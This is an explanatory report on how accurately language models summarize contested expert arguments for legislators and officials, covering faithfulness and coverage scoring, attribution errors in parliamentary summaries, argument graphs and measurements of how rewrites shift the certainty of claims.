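# How accurately language models summarize contested expert arguments for policy audiences

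## What a digest must preserve, and who relies on one

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue a passage word by word. The many people who use these programs to shorten documents include legislators, officials, their staff and advisers, and the security professionals who inform them, a group this report calls the policy audience. They get a digest, which is any condensed version of a source made for a reader who will probably not read the source, such as a summary, a written brief or a podcast script.

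Officials relied on digests long before computers wrote them. A contested argument, one whose premises or conclusion informed experts dispute, is hard for a person or a program to summarize. A digest of a budget can be checked against the figures, but there is no agreed figure for how likely AI is to help someone black out a region. A digest of that dispute can only be judged on whether it correctly reports what each expert claimed, how sure each was, and why they disagree.

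In an invented example, two experts discuss AI, the electricity grid and licensing, a rule that would require developers to get government permission for their most advanced models.

- Expert A puts the chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack causes a regional blackout within five years at 10 to 20%, and thinks licensing advanced models would probably lower it.
- Expert B puts the chance below 2%, because operators can isolate control systems (the computers that run grid equipment), and thinks licensing might slow defenders more than attackers.
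- Both call the public evidence thin.

A model's digest of the exchange reads:

> "Experts warn that AI could cause a regional blackout within five years. Licensing advanced models would reduce the risk, though some disagree."

Those 22 words are clear and would not look odd to someone who had not followed the exchange. But that reader could not tell from them that one of the two experts puts the chance of the blackout below 2%.

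### Why shortening forces choices

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) recount in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* that early summarization programs mostly copied passages from the source. This at least preserved the wording of the copied sentences, whereas a language model writes new ones. Given a document and an instruction such as "summarize this in 100 words", the model produces the summary one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on the document, the instruction and the summary so far. This procedure doesn't include checking the summary against a list of the source's claims unless a developer adds that step.

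A digest's word limit leaves little room for what accompanies a claim. This includes the hedge, a word or phrase such as "may", "probably" or "suggests" that limits how certain the claim sounds. It also includes the attribution, which identifies who holds the claim, and the reasons behind it. All of these are easy to drop because the sentence still works without them. Removing "probably" from Expert A's claim that "licensing would probably lower the risk" leaves a grammatical sentence that overstates the expert's certainty.

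The 2025 paper *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* suggests which information models drop first when they summarize. Researchers had 13 models summarize the same documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. They then split the full answers to questions about each document into single claims and measured the share of claims that each summary supported. For 200 clinical trial abstracts, even the 10-word summaries included the study's topic and the condition being treated. The study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mostly in summaries of 100 words or more.

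Three physicians disagreed with that order. They rated the question about significant statistical results 5 out of 5 for importance, whereas the models' summaries implied a score of about 2.5. When asked directly, the models rated the same question 4, so a model's stated priorities poorly predict what its summaries will keep. Over all the documents, the correlation between what models kept and what human experts valued averaged only 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Human experts did not agree very well with each other either, least of all on astrophysics papers.

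The newest model in that experiment dates from August 2024 and most of the texts were technical, so the exact ordering may not hold for current models or for policy debate. The parallel is still worrying, because statistical significance in a clinical trial and "10 to 20%" in a forecast play roughly the same role in helping readers decide how much weight to give the headline claim.

Speaking order also matters. When Cunningham and colleagues had five models summarize European Parliament debates, the summaries systematically left out speeches from the middle. Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not fix this. Hearings and expert panels have a similar format, so speakers in the middle probably face the same risk.

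### Faithfulness, factual correctness and coverage

A digest is faithful if the source supports its claims. A prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) applies this test strictly, telling the evaluator to pass a summary sentence only if every factual claim in it is "directly supported by, or trivially entailed by" the source, and to fail it if in doubt. Faithfulness does not depend on truth, so a digest that accurately repeats an expert's mistake is still faithful. Suppose the model had added that hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015. That is true, but neither expert mentioned it, so the sentence would be unfaithful. A reader would take it as part of the experts' case and might think the evidence stronger than either of them does.

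*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) defines the distinction precisely. Let D be the document, E reliable knowledge from outside it, and s a sentence in the summary.

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Supported | D implies s |
| Contradicting | D implies that s is false |
| Out-Dependent | D alone does not imply s, but D and E together do |
| Fabricated | s does not contradict D, and D and E together do not imply it |

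In Ding and colleagues' example of an Out-Dependent sentence, a news story about the golfer Jack Nicklaus mentions six green jackets, and the summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. That is correct, but a reader could infer it from the story only by knowing that Masters winners receive a green jacket. Ding and colleagues labeled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries this way. About 6% of the sentences by GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, were unfaithful, and about 9% of the sentences across all the models were Out-Dependent.

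These rates come mainly from short passages about plain facts, and models could easily do worse on contested arguments. Ding and colleagues assume that the document and outside knowledge never conflict. That is reasonable for golf, but in the blackout dispute the experts disagree about what belongs in E. If a model adds, as common knowledge, that grid operators can cut their control systems off from attackers, its summary favors Expert B. The strict rule, which counts even a true statement as unfaithful if it is absent from the source, is therefore safer for contested arguments.

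The strict rule can penalize useful background, which human writers often add on purpose to help the reader. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) report that, on a set of science news summaries, the human-written ones scored below the average of five models when evaluators accepted only what the source contained, but recovered when evaluators checked claims against outside knowledge. An evaluator who wants to be fair to useful background can score factual correctness separately, as Liu and colleagues do, without counting it as faithfulness.

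Coverage is the share of the source's important claims that the digest conveys. Readers can check coverage by looking for the source's claims in the digest, and faithfulness by looking for support in the source for the digest's claims. The one-line digest "Both experts call the public evidence thin" is entirely faithful but has almost no coverage. Annotation rules usually separate the two. Under the rules in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), a sentence remains faithful even if it omits some or all of the details.

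The same rules also let a sentence use broader terms than the source, provided that it maintains the original information. This is a problem for contested arguments, because annotators might disagree about whether "could" is just a broader term for "10 to 20%". If nobody has listed the number among the important claims, coverage will not reflect the loss either. A certainty distortion, in which a model's rewrite makes a claim sound more or less certain, therefore needs its own measure.

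An overall impression of a summary cannot replace separate scores for each quality. Liu and colleagues had people rate human summaries and those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without knowing which was which. On five-point scales, the human summaries led by 0.17 to 0.51 on faithfulness and informativeness, which is close to coverage. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 led by 0.13 to 0.25 on coherence, or how well the text fits together. Stronger models have come out since, and the gap in content may have narrowed. But the models did best on coherence, the only one of the four rated qualities that a reader can fully judge without opening the source.

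### Judging a digest when the experts disagree

Because there is no agreed answer, the evaluator checks the digest against what each expert said, which makes attribution part of the content. Cunningham, Cross and Greene point out that standard automatic metrics miss attribution because they compare the words or meaning of a summary with the source as a whole. A summary that reports a speaker's opposition as support can still score well, since nearly everything else matches. A summary that omits a speaker can also score well if it includes someone with a similar position.

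A digest must also preserve the reasons, in roughly their original proportions. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) map a debate with the proposals at the roots and each argument supporting or attacking a proposal or another argument, then compare this with a map of the summary. In their invented example, a debate contains six arguments about two proposals, and most of the arguments about the first proposal oppose it. One summary keeps four arguments but drops both direct attacks on that proposal, which now seems to have the debate's support. Another keeps only three arguments but is more faithful to the debate, because the proposal still comes out opposed.

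A summary can mislead readers even if every sentence in it passes a faithfulness check. This can happen through a framing shift, which is a change in tone, emphasis or order that favors a different reading, even if the individual facts stay correct. A summary should preserve the source's balance of views, which may be uneven. If nine experts agree and one dissents, giving the dissenter as much space as the other nine combined would also distort the source.

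Even mapping the original debate involves judgment. When Cunningham and colleagues asked coders with expertise in EU politics whether one argument supported another, attacked it or did neither, the coders agreed on 76.6% of the pairs. Judging a digest against what each expert argued also does not settle which expert is right. A faithful digest keeps the weaknesses of an argument, and the policymaker still has to deal with them.

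### Who uses these tools

The best figures on use come from a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff by Penta Group, a research and advisory firm, between February 3 and April 20, 2026. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*, 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025, which puts it on a par with experts and web searches. The most common use is background research on policies and issues (42%), followed by writing and editing (40%). Six in ten use AI at least once a day, but the share is higher among Republicans (69%) than Democrats (57%), so any distortion in digests would reach the two parties unequally.

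Some of the respondents behind these numbers may not work in government, because Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) describes the sample as including "key opinion formers", a group Axios doesn't mention. Using AI to "inform a perspective" could also mean asking it a quick factual question rather than reading a digest.

The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, from August 2026, draws on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers. Both chambers have cleared chatbots for official work, and the House bought 6,000 licenses for Microsoft's Copilot, about half of which are now in use. Staff use chatbots to prepare hearing questions and draft amendments, and most of those interviewed did not know the rules. One aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's summary of an amendment into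 the public record with the line "Claude responded:" still in it. Senator Tommy Tuberville talks with ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives and said it is like talking to an expert, though not one who is always correct.

The Senate expects its staff to use these tools for digests. The memo in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot* lists "summarizing information" and "preparing talking points and briefing material" among Copilot's uses. By April 2026, every Senate user could have a free license for either Gemini or ChatGPT in addition to Copilot, according to the Senate Sergeant at Arms's statement to appropriators (Hemingway 2026, *Testimony of the Honorable Jennifer A. Hemingway*). McDaniel (2026), *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, reports that in September Senate offices still could not use the more advanced tools at the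 center of the debate over AI safety. An evaluator should therefore test the product an office has, which may be weaker than the best one on the market. The fact that a tool is available also doesn't show that its summaries are good. When the Congressional Research Service tried AI on bill summaries, less than 3% of the results met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026).

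Other surveys support this but are less useful. Avoq's *2026 Media Habits Report* (2026) reports that 96% of Washington policy insiders use AI, but that includes personal use. For countries outside the United States, the headline figure in ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) covers public servants in general, few of whom would be weighing expert disputes.

Neither the Penta survey nor the Post's reporting measures how often staff read a digest in place of the source. The closest thing to evidence is a handful of interviews by the Washington Examiner in spring 2025. A trainer of congressional staff described aides who use a model to extract the main points from witnesses' written testimony before a hearing. A Senate committee staffer had ChatGPT summarize agency reports of 40 to 50 pages and did not open every original: "If something jumps out, I go to the full report."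 This is a sensible way to handle a lot of reading, but it relies on the summary to show which reports are worth opening, so a caveat or dissenting view that the model left out won't prompt anyone to check the original.

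## Checking claims and arguments against the source

To catch what a digest leaves out, an evaluator starts from the source and lists its claims before looking at the digest. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose documents from both sides of the dispute.
2. Split them into single claims.
3. Record who holds each claim, and which other claims it supports or attacks.
4. Ask the original authors to confirm or correct the list.
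5. Match in both directions, looking for each digest statement in the source and for each listed claim in the digest.

Early automatic methods had no such list. ROUGE, from 2004, counts the word sequences that two texts share, so it penalizes a fair paraphrase. BERTScore, from 2020, compares the meanings of words. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* illustrates how both can miss misattribution, using an invented debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste of money, and Ringo prefers pastries. When Cunningham and colleagues swapped John's and Paul's opinions in a summary, it scored 0.72 on BERTScore and 0.58 on ROUGE, while a legitimate paraphrase scored only 0.62 and 0.07. Researchers also tried models that judge whether one text implies another, and by 2023 they had methods such as FActScore, which breaks a long text into single facts and checks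 each one.

### Building the list of claims

The documents from the two sides should be similar in length and type. If a model summarizes a 40-page report together with a two-page op-ed, it may favor one of them for reasons unrelated to the argument. Models also favor text in some parts of a long input, so the evaluator should repeat the test with the documents in the opposite order.

*MMLDSum-LLM* (2026), a study of long-document summarization, includes a prompt with usable rules for splitting text into claims. The prompt defines a claim as the smallest complete statement that someone can judge true or false. Each claim must contain one fact, keep every number and name unchanged, and add nothing by inference. Any modifier that states a separate fact becomes its own claim. A hedge such as "probably" states no separate fact, so it has to stay with its claim.

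Models differ in how finely they split a text into claims. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o extracted about 22 claims per article on average, and Gemma-27b about 14. The same digest could therefore get a different coverage score if a different model listed the claims. It is safer to fix one list in advance and use it for every digest.

A short digest cannot include everything, so the list of claims also needs to be ranked by importance. *SAUCE* (2026), a method for scoring summaries of conversations, has a model extract only the N most important facts, where N depends on the conversation's length and how much the summary should compress it. *Beyond Precision* (2026), which deals with long answers to questions, keeps the minor facts but gives them less weight. Letting a model decide what is important would be risky for contested arguments, because the points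 models select as important match experts' choices poorly. The experts could instead rank their own claims before they see any digest.

An author's confirmation matters most for the links between claims. Outside coders often disagree about these links, but an author can usually say whether a sentence was an objection or a concession. Authors should confirm only their own claims, because an opponent might prefer a weaker version of them.

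For the blackout example, the list has five entries:

| Source claim | Held by | Bearing on licensing | In the digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of an AI-assisted regional blackout within five years is 10 to 20% | Expert A | Supports | Touched, without the number |
| Licensing would probably lower the risk | Expert A | Supports | Touched, without "probably" |
| The chance is below 2%, because operators can isolate control systems | Expert B | Attacks | Missing |
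| Licensing might slow defenders more than attackers | Expert B | Attacks | Touched only by "some disagree" |
| The public evidence is thin | Both | Neither | Missing |

### Scoring support and coverage

Two fractions summarize the match:

- **Support** = digest statements that the source supports ÷ all statements in the digest
- **Coverage** = listed source claims that the digest conveys ÷ all listed source claims

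*SAUCE* computes both scores. GPT-4o splits the summary and the conversation into facts, and a smaller model judges whether the other text implies each fact. The program also lists which facts passed and failed, which is more useful than the scores alone. An unsupported fact in the summary points to an invention or distortion, and an unmatched fact in the conversation points to an omission.

The blackout digest contains three statements: experts warn that AI could cause a regional blackout within five years, licensing advanced models would reduce the risk, and some disagree. A lenient evaluator, who asks only whether the source discusses each topic, passes all three, so the digest gets 100% for support. Three of the source's five claims appear in the digest in some form, so it gets 60% for coverage.

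A strict evaluator also checks who holds each claim and how sure they are. "Experts warn" fails because it attributes the warning to both experts, and Expert B puts the chance below 2%. The statement about licensing fails because it presents Expert A's view as fact, omitting the "probably" and the attribution. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a classification of errors in dialogue summaries, calls this second problem viewpoint distortion, in which a narrator outside the conversation assumes that what a speaker said is true. "Some disagree" passes, although only one person disagrees. Only one of the three statements is now supported, and it is the least informative.

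Coverage falls even further, to zero of the five claims, if a claim counts only when the digest conveys its content, who holds it and how certain they are. The source supports "Some disagree," but that statement doesn't convey Expert B's objection, so the evaluator has to check both whether the source supports the digest's statements and whether the digest conveys the source's claims.

The lenient score is misleading because models rarely get the topic wrong. A good digest and a bad one would both score close to 100%, so the score would barely help an office compare two products. The strict score separates them, but it depends on how the list divides the claims. Listing Expert B's reason as a separate claim would lower the lenient coverage from three in five to three in six, even if the digest stayed the same. A pass-or-fail check on certainty is also crude because it treats omitting "probably"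 as just as serious as omitting "10 to 20%".

Sentences without factual content also need a rule. The strict prompt in *Averaging Bias* labels phrases such as "In summary" as faithful. Many such phrases in a digest raise its support score, so it is better to leave them out of the count.

### Finding the right passage

To check a statement, a person or program must first find the passage it came from. Many programs look for the most similar sentence, but a sentence that contradicts the statement often uses nearly the same words. *Where did you get that?* (2025) reports tests of such matching on several collections, including cyber threat intelligence and disaster reports. The larger matching model found better passages overall, but also more passages that refuted the statement. Many of the contradictions in the disaster reports came from facts that had changed over time. An expert who revises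 a forecast could easily create the same kind of contradiction.

Similarity scores can also miss differences in numbers. *Classifying and benchmarking LLM-extracted summaries for policy evaluation* (Dzebo and Kappe, 2026), a brief from the Stockholm Environment Institute, reports that generic models treat statements such as "achieved 40% of the target" and "achieved 90% of the target" as nearly identical. The institute used a language model to extract 81,758 short summaries from 2,164 policy evaluations and audits, and reports about 85% agreement with human coding. It then trained classifiers to grade what the summaries said about each policy, such as whether it was effective. The brief gives the classifiers' mean accuracy as 90%, but the nine figures it lists average about 85%.

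That result is useful for sorting thousands of audits, but agreement on coding doesn't show that the source supports a summary's claims or that the summary covers the source's points. A summary can lead to the right grade even if it leaves out a caveat. Before grading, the institute's program also removes openings such as "The audit report notes that" because they don't help the classifier, but in a summary of a contested argument, those words would attribute the claim to its source.

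Evaluators can also check a summary by asking questions instead of measuring similarity. In *LongSumEval* (2026), a model answers questions about the source using only the summary, and must write "unanswerable" if the information is missing. To check consistency, the program asks questions about the summary's claims and compares the answers from the summary with those from the source. An evaluator of the blackout digest could ask what chance Expert B gives and why. Both answers would be "unanswerable", which is easier for an official to interpret than a coverage score of 0.6.

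### Long documents lose more than they distort

*ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) applied claim-by-claim scoring to arguments in 1,049 Canadian legal opinions and 40 computer graphics articles. GPT-4o split each important argument into single facts, and a model labeled every fact as covered, missing or wrong in the summary. An argument's score is the share of its facts that the summary covers, and the summary's score is the average across arguments. An argument with 20 facts therefore counts as much as one with two.

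The legal opinions are hard to summarize because only about 8% of their text is argument, yet that material makes up two-thirds of the human summaries. When GPT-4o graded summaries of a sample of 100 opinions, it found that the eight models left out 36 to 56% of the facts and got only 2 to 5% wrong. The best models scored about 0.7, and the human summaries scored 0.98. That gap probably exaggerates the human advantage, because the human summaries appear to have determined which legal arguments counted as important. The graphics articles allow a fairer comparison because annotators had rated each sentence's relevance separately. On those articles, the best model scored 0.80 and the humans scored 0.84.

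The summaries of the legal opinions preserved conclusions better than issues and reasons. If a policy digest did the same, an official would learn that one expert favors licensing but not why, and could not judge whether the other expert had answered the argument.

These were small open models from 2024, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and current leading models probably omit less. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) still describes omission as central to summary quality in such documents, but it also studies small models, and its comparison of omission with faithfulness relies on the same research group's work.

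Claim-by-claim scores match expert opinion only slightly better than older scores do. On 87 legal summaries, Elaraby and Litman found a correlation of 0.59 between claim-by-claim scores and two legal experts' ratings, compared with 0.54 for ROUGE. The better reason to use claim-by-claim scores is that they show which argument a summary left out.

### RAND's test on policy reports

The closest published test to a policy office's own reading comes from RAND, a US policy research institute. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to judge how truthful claims about RAND reports were, based on the reports themselves. A model drafted claims for the test, but it struggled to write complex ones, and the researchers had to correct its drafts substantially. Anyone who automates the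 claim list may need to make similar corrections.

The systems had to choose among six categories of truthfulness, and their overall accuracy was between 48% and 54%. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *The Mirage of Grounded AI*, a commentary by ChatGPT-5.5 on the full report, lists the categories as explicitly true, true by inference, partly true, divergent positions, contradicted and unsupported. Because a chatbot wrote the commentary, its details need checking against the report. The list does fit RAND's own summary, which mentions unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies, inferred reasoning and conflicting opinions.

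According to Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, the test used 240 claims from 14 reports, with 16 experts validating them, and compared three set-ups:

| System | How it reads the report | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) | Searches for relevant passages and gives them to the model | 48% |
| GraphRAG | Also organizes the material as a network of connected items | 54% |
| Long context | Gives the model much longer stretches of text at once | 53% |

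Accuracy rose to 75 to 80% when the researchers reduced the six categories to true or false. Much of the difficulty was therefore in the finer distinctions. For example, one claim was that several signs of stress among teachers had all increased by a statistically significant amount. GraphRAG marked it true, but the expert marked it partly true because the report did not identify a significant increase in one of them, "difficulty coping".

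The systems judged claims written by people and a model, some of them deliberately close to the truth. A model writing a summary chooses its own claims and can keep to easy ones, so the result does not mean that half the sentences in a digest are wrong. *Sci2Pol* (2025), a benchmark for turning scientific papers into policy briefs, also treats summarization and verification as separate tasks, in a series of stages meant to mirror how people write. RAND's figures are more relevant to an office that wants such a system to do the matching in step five, where it would have to detect the same kind of error that GraphRAG missed.

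The results are also hard to compare with human performance. According to the commentary, RAND did not measure how often two experts would choose the same category. Only 17 of the 240 claims were highly difficult, and each concerned a single report, whereas an official comparing two experts usually has at least two documents.

### Who said what in the European Parliament

*Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), a study of AI meeting assistants, lists several errors that an evaluator could look for in a hearing summary. An assistant may attribute a statement to the wrong speaker, present a tentative discussion as a decision, or change someone's reasons, for instance by saying that a speaker objected to the cost when they had objected to the appearance. The last error is easy to miss because the summary still names the right person and puts them on the right side.

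In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham and colleagues test attribution by having a model reconstruct each speech from the summary alone. The model lists the issues, positions, arguments and proposals that the summary attributes to one named speaker, and BERTScore compares this list with what the speaker said. In the doughnut debate, the summary with the two opinions swapped now scores 0.50, correctly below the paraphrase at 0.56, though the margin is small. Three human experts checked reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate.

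The researchers applied this to five models' summaries of 1,242 speeches from 50 debates held in 2005 and 2006. GPT-5 was the only model without a significant dip for speakers in the middle. All the models represented speakers of less widely used languages less faithfully, even when they worked from the Parliament's official English translations. Some of that loss may come from the translations, which often pass through a third language.

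The summaries also represented speakers from left-of-center parties better. To see why, the researchers measured separately how much of each speech the summary included and how much of what it attributed to the speaker matched the speech. The gap arose mainly because the summaries left out more of what right-of-center speakers said, so an evaluator who checked only for false statements about those speakers would miss most of it.

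The best remedy in the study was to split the work into steps. The model first summarized each speech under fixed headings, then combined the positions, issues, arguments and proposals separately, and finally wrote the debate summary. This reduced the effect of speaking order for all five models, but the party and language differences remained. A committee office could do the same with witness testimony, and staff could check the intermediate summaries.

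### Debates as graphs

The debate maps that Cunningham and colleagues introduced in 2026 are graphs that give every proposal and argument a strength, so that dropped objections show up in the numbers. Each proposal starts at 0.5. Each argument from a speech starts at 0.2, and its own supporters and attackers can raise or lower it. For a group of arguments with strengths v₁, v₂ and so on, the combined strength is

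1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…

A proposal's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5(s − a), where s is the combined strength of the arguments for it and a is the combined strength of the arguments against it. A result above 0.5 means the arguments for the proposal are stronger overall.

In the blackout exchange, the proposal is to license advanced models. If we ignore links between the experts' arguments, two claims support it and two attack it. Each side has a combined strength of 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, so the proposal's strength stays at 0.5. The digest has two supporting statements but only one attack, "some disagree", with a strength of 0.2. This raises the proposal's strength to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.36 − 0.2) = 0.58.

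The method then checks five formal properties:

| Property | Definition | Blackout exchange and digest |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Share of arguments that connect, directly or through others, to a proposal | 4 of 5 in the exchange, 3 of 3 in the digest |
| Pro-con ratio | Arguments for a proposal ÷ all arguments for or against it | 2 of 4 in the exchange, 2 of 3 in the digest |
| Acceptability consistency | Share of proposals that stay acceptable or stay unacceptable. An acceptable proposal belongs to a set of arguments that is free of conflict, answers every attack on its members, and cannot grow without breaking those rules | 1 of 1 |
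| Balance consistency | Share of proposals that keep the same status: net support, net opposition or neither | 0 of 1 |
| Accuracy within a margin | Share of proposals whose strength changes by no more than a set amount, here 0.1 | 1 of 1 |

The summary passes the acceptability test only because licensing faces an unanswered objection in both versions, which makes it unacceptable however many arguments support it. Likewise, in the two real debates that Cunningham and colleagues examined, no proposal was acceptable at any point, so every summary got a perfect score.

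The balance test was much harder to pass. Summaries by two Claude models, Sonnet and the smaller Haiku, kept the balance for only 19 to 53% of the proposals. The share of proposals whose strength changed by no more than 0.1 ranged from zero to 52%. BERTScore barely distinguished the four summaries, with all scores between 0.82 and 0.84.

One proposal asked the European Commission and member states to continue a program called Better Regulation. Its strength in the debate was 0.47, or slight net opposition. In Haiku's summary its strength rose to 0.89, because the summary kept three supporting points and only one attack. Sonnet's summary included six attacks, and the strength was 0.54. Both summaries fail the balance test, though a reader of Sonnet's would still see a divided debate. Evenly contested proposals fail this test easily, because a small change in strength can switch them between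 net opposition and net support. Evaluators should therefore report the size of the change along with the test result.

Some of the measured distortion probably comes from errors in the graph. Claude Haiku drew the links between arguments, and in a separate test it agreed with the human coders on only 68% of pairs. One point it counted as support for the Better Regulation program was a speaker's argument that the EU cannot isolate itself and must ensure growth, jobs and competitiveness, which does not mention regulation. For a few expert documents, people could avoid this problem by drawing the graph by hand from links the authors confirmed.

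Even a perfect graph would not replace the list of claims, because the five properties compare how each proposal stands in the debate and in the summary, but don't match the individual arguments. If a model replaced Expert B's point about defenders with an invented objection about cost, the graph would have the same shape and the licensing proposal would have the same strength.

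## Measuring whether certainty is preserved

To measure certainty distortion, an evaluator has to compare how sure each claim sounds before and after the rewrite. A pass-or-fail check can't show how much a claim's certainty has changed, and the debate graph gives an argument the same starting strength whether the speaker was sure of it or only suggested it as a possibility.

### Why counting hedges is not enough

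The obvious method, counting words such as "may" and "suggests" in the source and the summary, can miss changes in certainty because other words also affect how certain a sentence sounds, as does tone of voice in a recording. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of researchers who wrote that they "show" a lasting effect from a single meal. A model's paraphrase says the analysis "proves" it. Neither version contains a hedge, so both counts are zero. In another example, a radiologist calls a cloudy area "concerning for pneumonia", and the rewrite says it indicates "a strong likelihood" of pneumonia. Each version has one expression of uncertainty, but the rewrite sounds much more certain.

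Programs that give each text its own certainty score can miss increases in certainty. One earlier classifier gave 0.997 out of 1 to a sentence saying that findings "suggested" the importance of something. When researchers changed the verb to "strongly support", the score rose only to 0.999. The classifier scored almost every sentence near the top of the scale, which left little room to register an increase.

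### How paired comparison works

Belem and colleagues instead put the source and the rewrite side by side. They use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, in this case GPT-5.4-mini. The procedure has four steps:

1. Label the source sentence and its rewrite "Text A" and "Text B", without showing which is which.
2. Have the judge explain what makes each text sound certain or uncertain, then choose one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle.
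3. Repeat the comparison with the texts in the opposite order, because LLM judges can favor a text for its position.
4. If the two answers agree on the direction but not the strength, keep the weaker one. If they disagree on the direction, count the pair as a tie.

In the notation of Belem and colleagues, c(x) is the certainty that text x expresses, from 0 to 1. For an original text x₀ and a model's version x_M, the difference is

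δ = c(x_M) − c(x₀)

A positive δ means that the rewrite sounds more certain, and a negative δ means that it sounds less certain. Nobody can observe c directly, so the judge estimates only the direction of δ and roughly how large it is. Certainty distortion (CD) for a set of texts is the share that shifted at all:

- **CD** = examples where δ ≠ 0 ÷ all examples
- **CD↑** = examples where δ > 0 ÷ all examples
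- **CD↓** = examples where δ < 0 ÷ all examples

CD is the share of sentences that become more certain plus the share that become less certain. If 10 of 100 sentences become more certain and 10 become less certain, CD is 20%, even though the average change might be zero.

To validate the judge, the researchers had 129 people compare the texts in 240 pairs. The annotators agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's answers correlated with the consensus at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for the average annotator. The judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for one more annotator, but what it measures is partly subjective.

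The judge also raises false alarms. In an earlier trial with only three possible answers, it correctly identified 99 of 100 sentences that researchers had made less certain and 91 of 100 that they had made more certain. But it reported a difference in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain. An evaluator should run the judge on some pairs meant to be equally certain and report the false-alarm rate next to the main result.

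### Rewriting science and radiology sentences

Belem and colleagues tested five models on 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports. The models paraphrased both kinds of sentence. They also rewrote the scientific findings as if for The New York Times and simplified the radiology sentences for patients. The table gives the percentage of outputs whose certainty shifted.

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, for patients | Average |
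|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 37.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 49.4 |

Rewriting the findings as news distorted them most. Claude and Gemini often switched to phrases such as "Scientists have discovered", while GPT-5.4-nano mostly kept the source's "We find". Journalists' articles about the same findings had a distortion rate of 23.9%, although the journalists did not have the same instructions as the models.

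Most of these shifts were small. Counting only the "Clearly" answers lowers the distortion rate in news rewriting to between 4.3% and 15.6%, so it would be wrong to say that three-quarters of the news versions seriously mislead readers.

Most models made sentences more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them less certain. The exceptions were GPT-5.4-nano and Llama on science, where they did both about equally often, and Llama on radiology, where it more often made sentences less certain. The tendency to add certainty was strongest for the most tentative scientific findings, and four of the five models strengthened 50 to 75% of them. This suggests that models may also overstate contested arguments, since careful experts hedge those a lot.

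Shortening explains part of the effect, because cutting words often cuts hedges. But even when the news version was within one word of the original's length, several models still increased the certainty about 45 to 55% of the time. So giving a model more space would probably not solve the problem.

Policy arguments may be more like the scientific findings than the radiology sentences. A claim about licensing AI is general, as a scientific finding is, and staff often want it in plain language. Belem and colleagues suggest that models distort science more because they have seen similar general claims in training and fall back on familiar wording, whereas a sentence about one patient's lungs is new. No experiment has tested this explanation.

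### Repeated rewriting, sampling and prompts

An official may read a summary of a brief that was itself a summary. To imitate this, the researchers had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times. Most of the distortion in the scientific sentences appeared in the first round, but in the radiology sentences it kept increasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five. In one example, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present".

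The radiology sentences had about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the scientific ones, so there were more for the models to remove. That might explain the difference, but the study doesn't establish that it does. An office can avoid the risk by writing each new version from the original document.

Models normally pick each next word partly at random, favoring the likelier ones. Greedy decoding always picks the likeliest word, which makes the output more repeatable. On the scientific sentences, it increased distortion by 9 to 20%, mostly toward greater certainty. An office that uses greedy decoding for consistency might therefore get digests that regularly overstate certainty.

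The researchers added three instructions to the prompt: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate (make things up), and preserve the degree of certainty. Together, these reduced average distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news versions. The instruction about certainty also made upward and downward shifts roughly equal. This removes the bias on average, but a reader of one digest still has about a 40% chance of getting a sentence whose certainty has shifted.

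### Larger models and whole documents

The figures that people helped validate come from single sentences, and four of the five models are small or low-cost. Belem and colleagues also tested larger models on two of the tasks, and they were not reliably better. In news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 distorted 55.7% of sentences, compared with Haiku's 74.8%, but GPT-5.4 distorted 46.1%, slightly more than its nano version. GPT-5.4 made 15.1% of sentences more certain and about twice as many less certain. The tendency to increase certainty is common but not universal, so an evaluator should measure it for the particular model an office uses.

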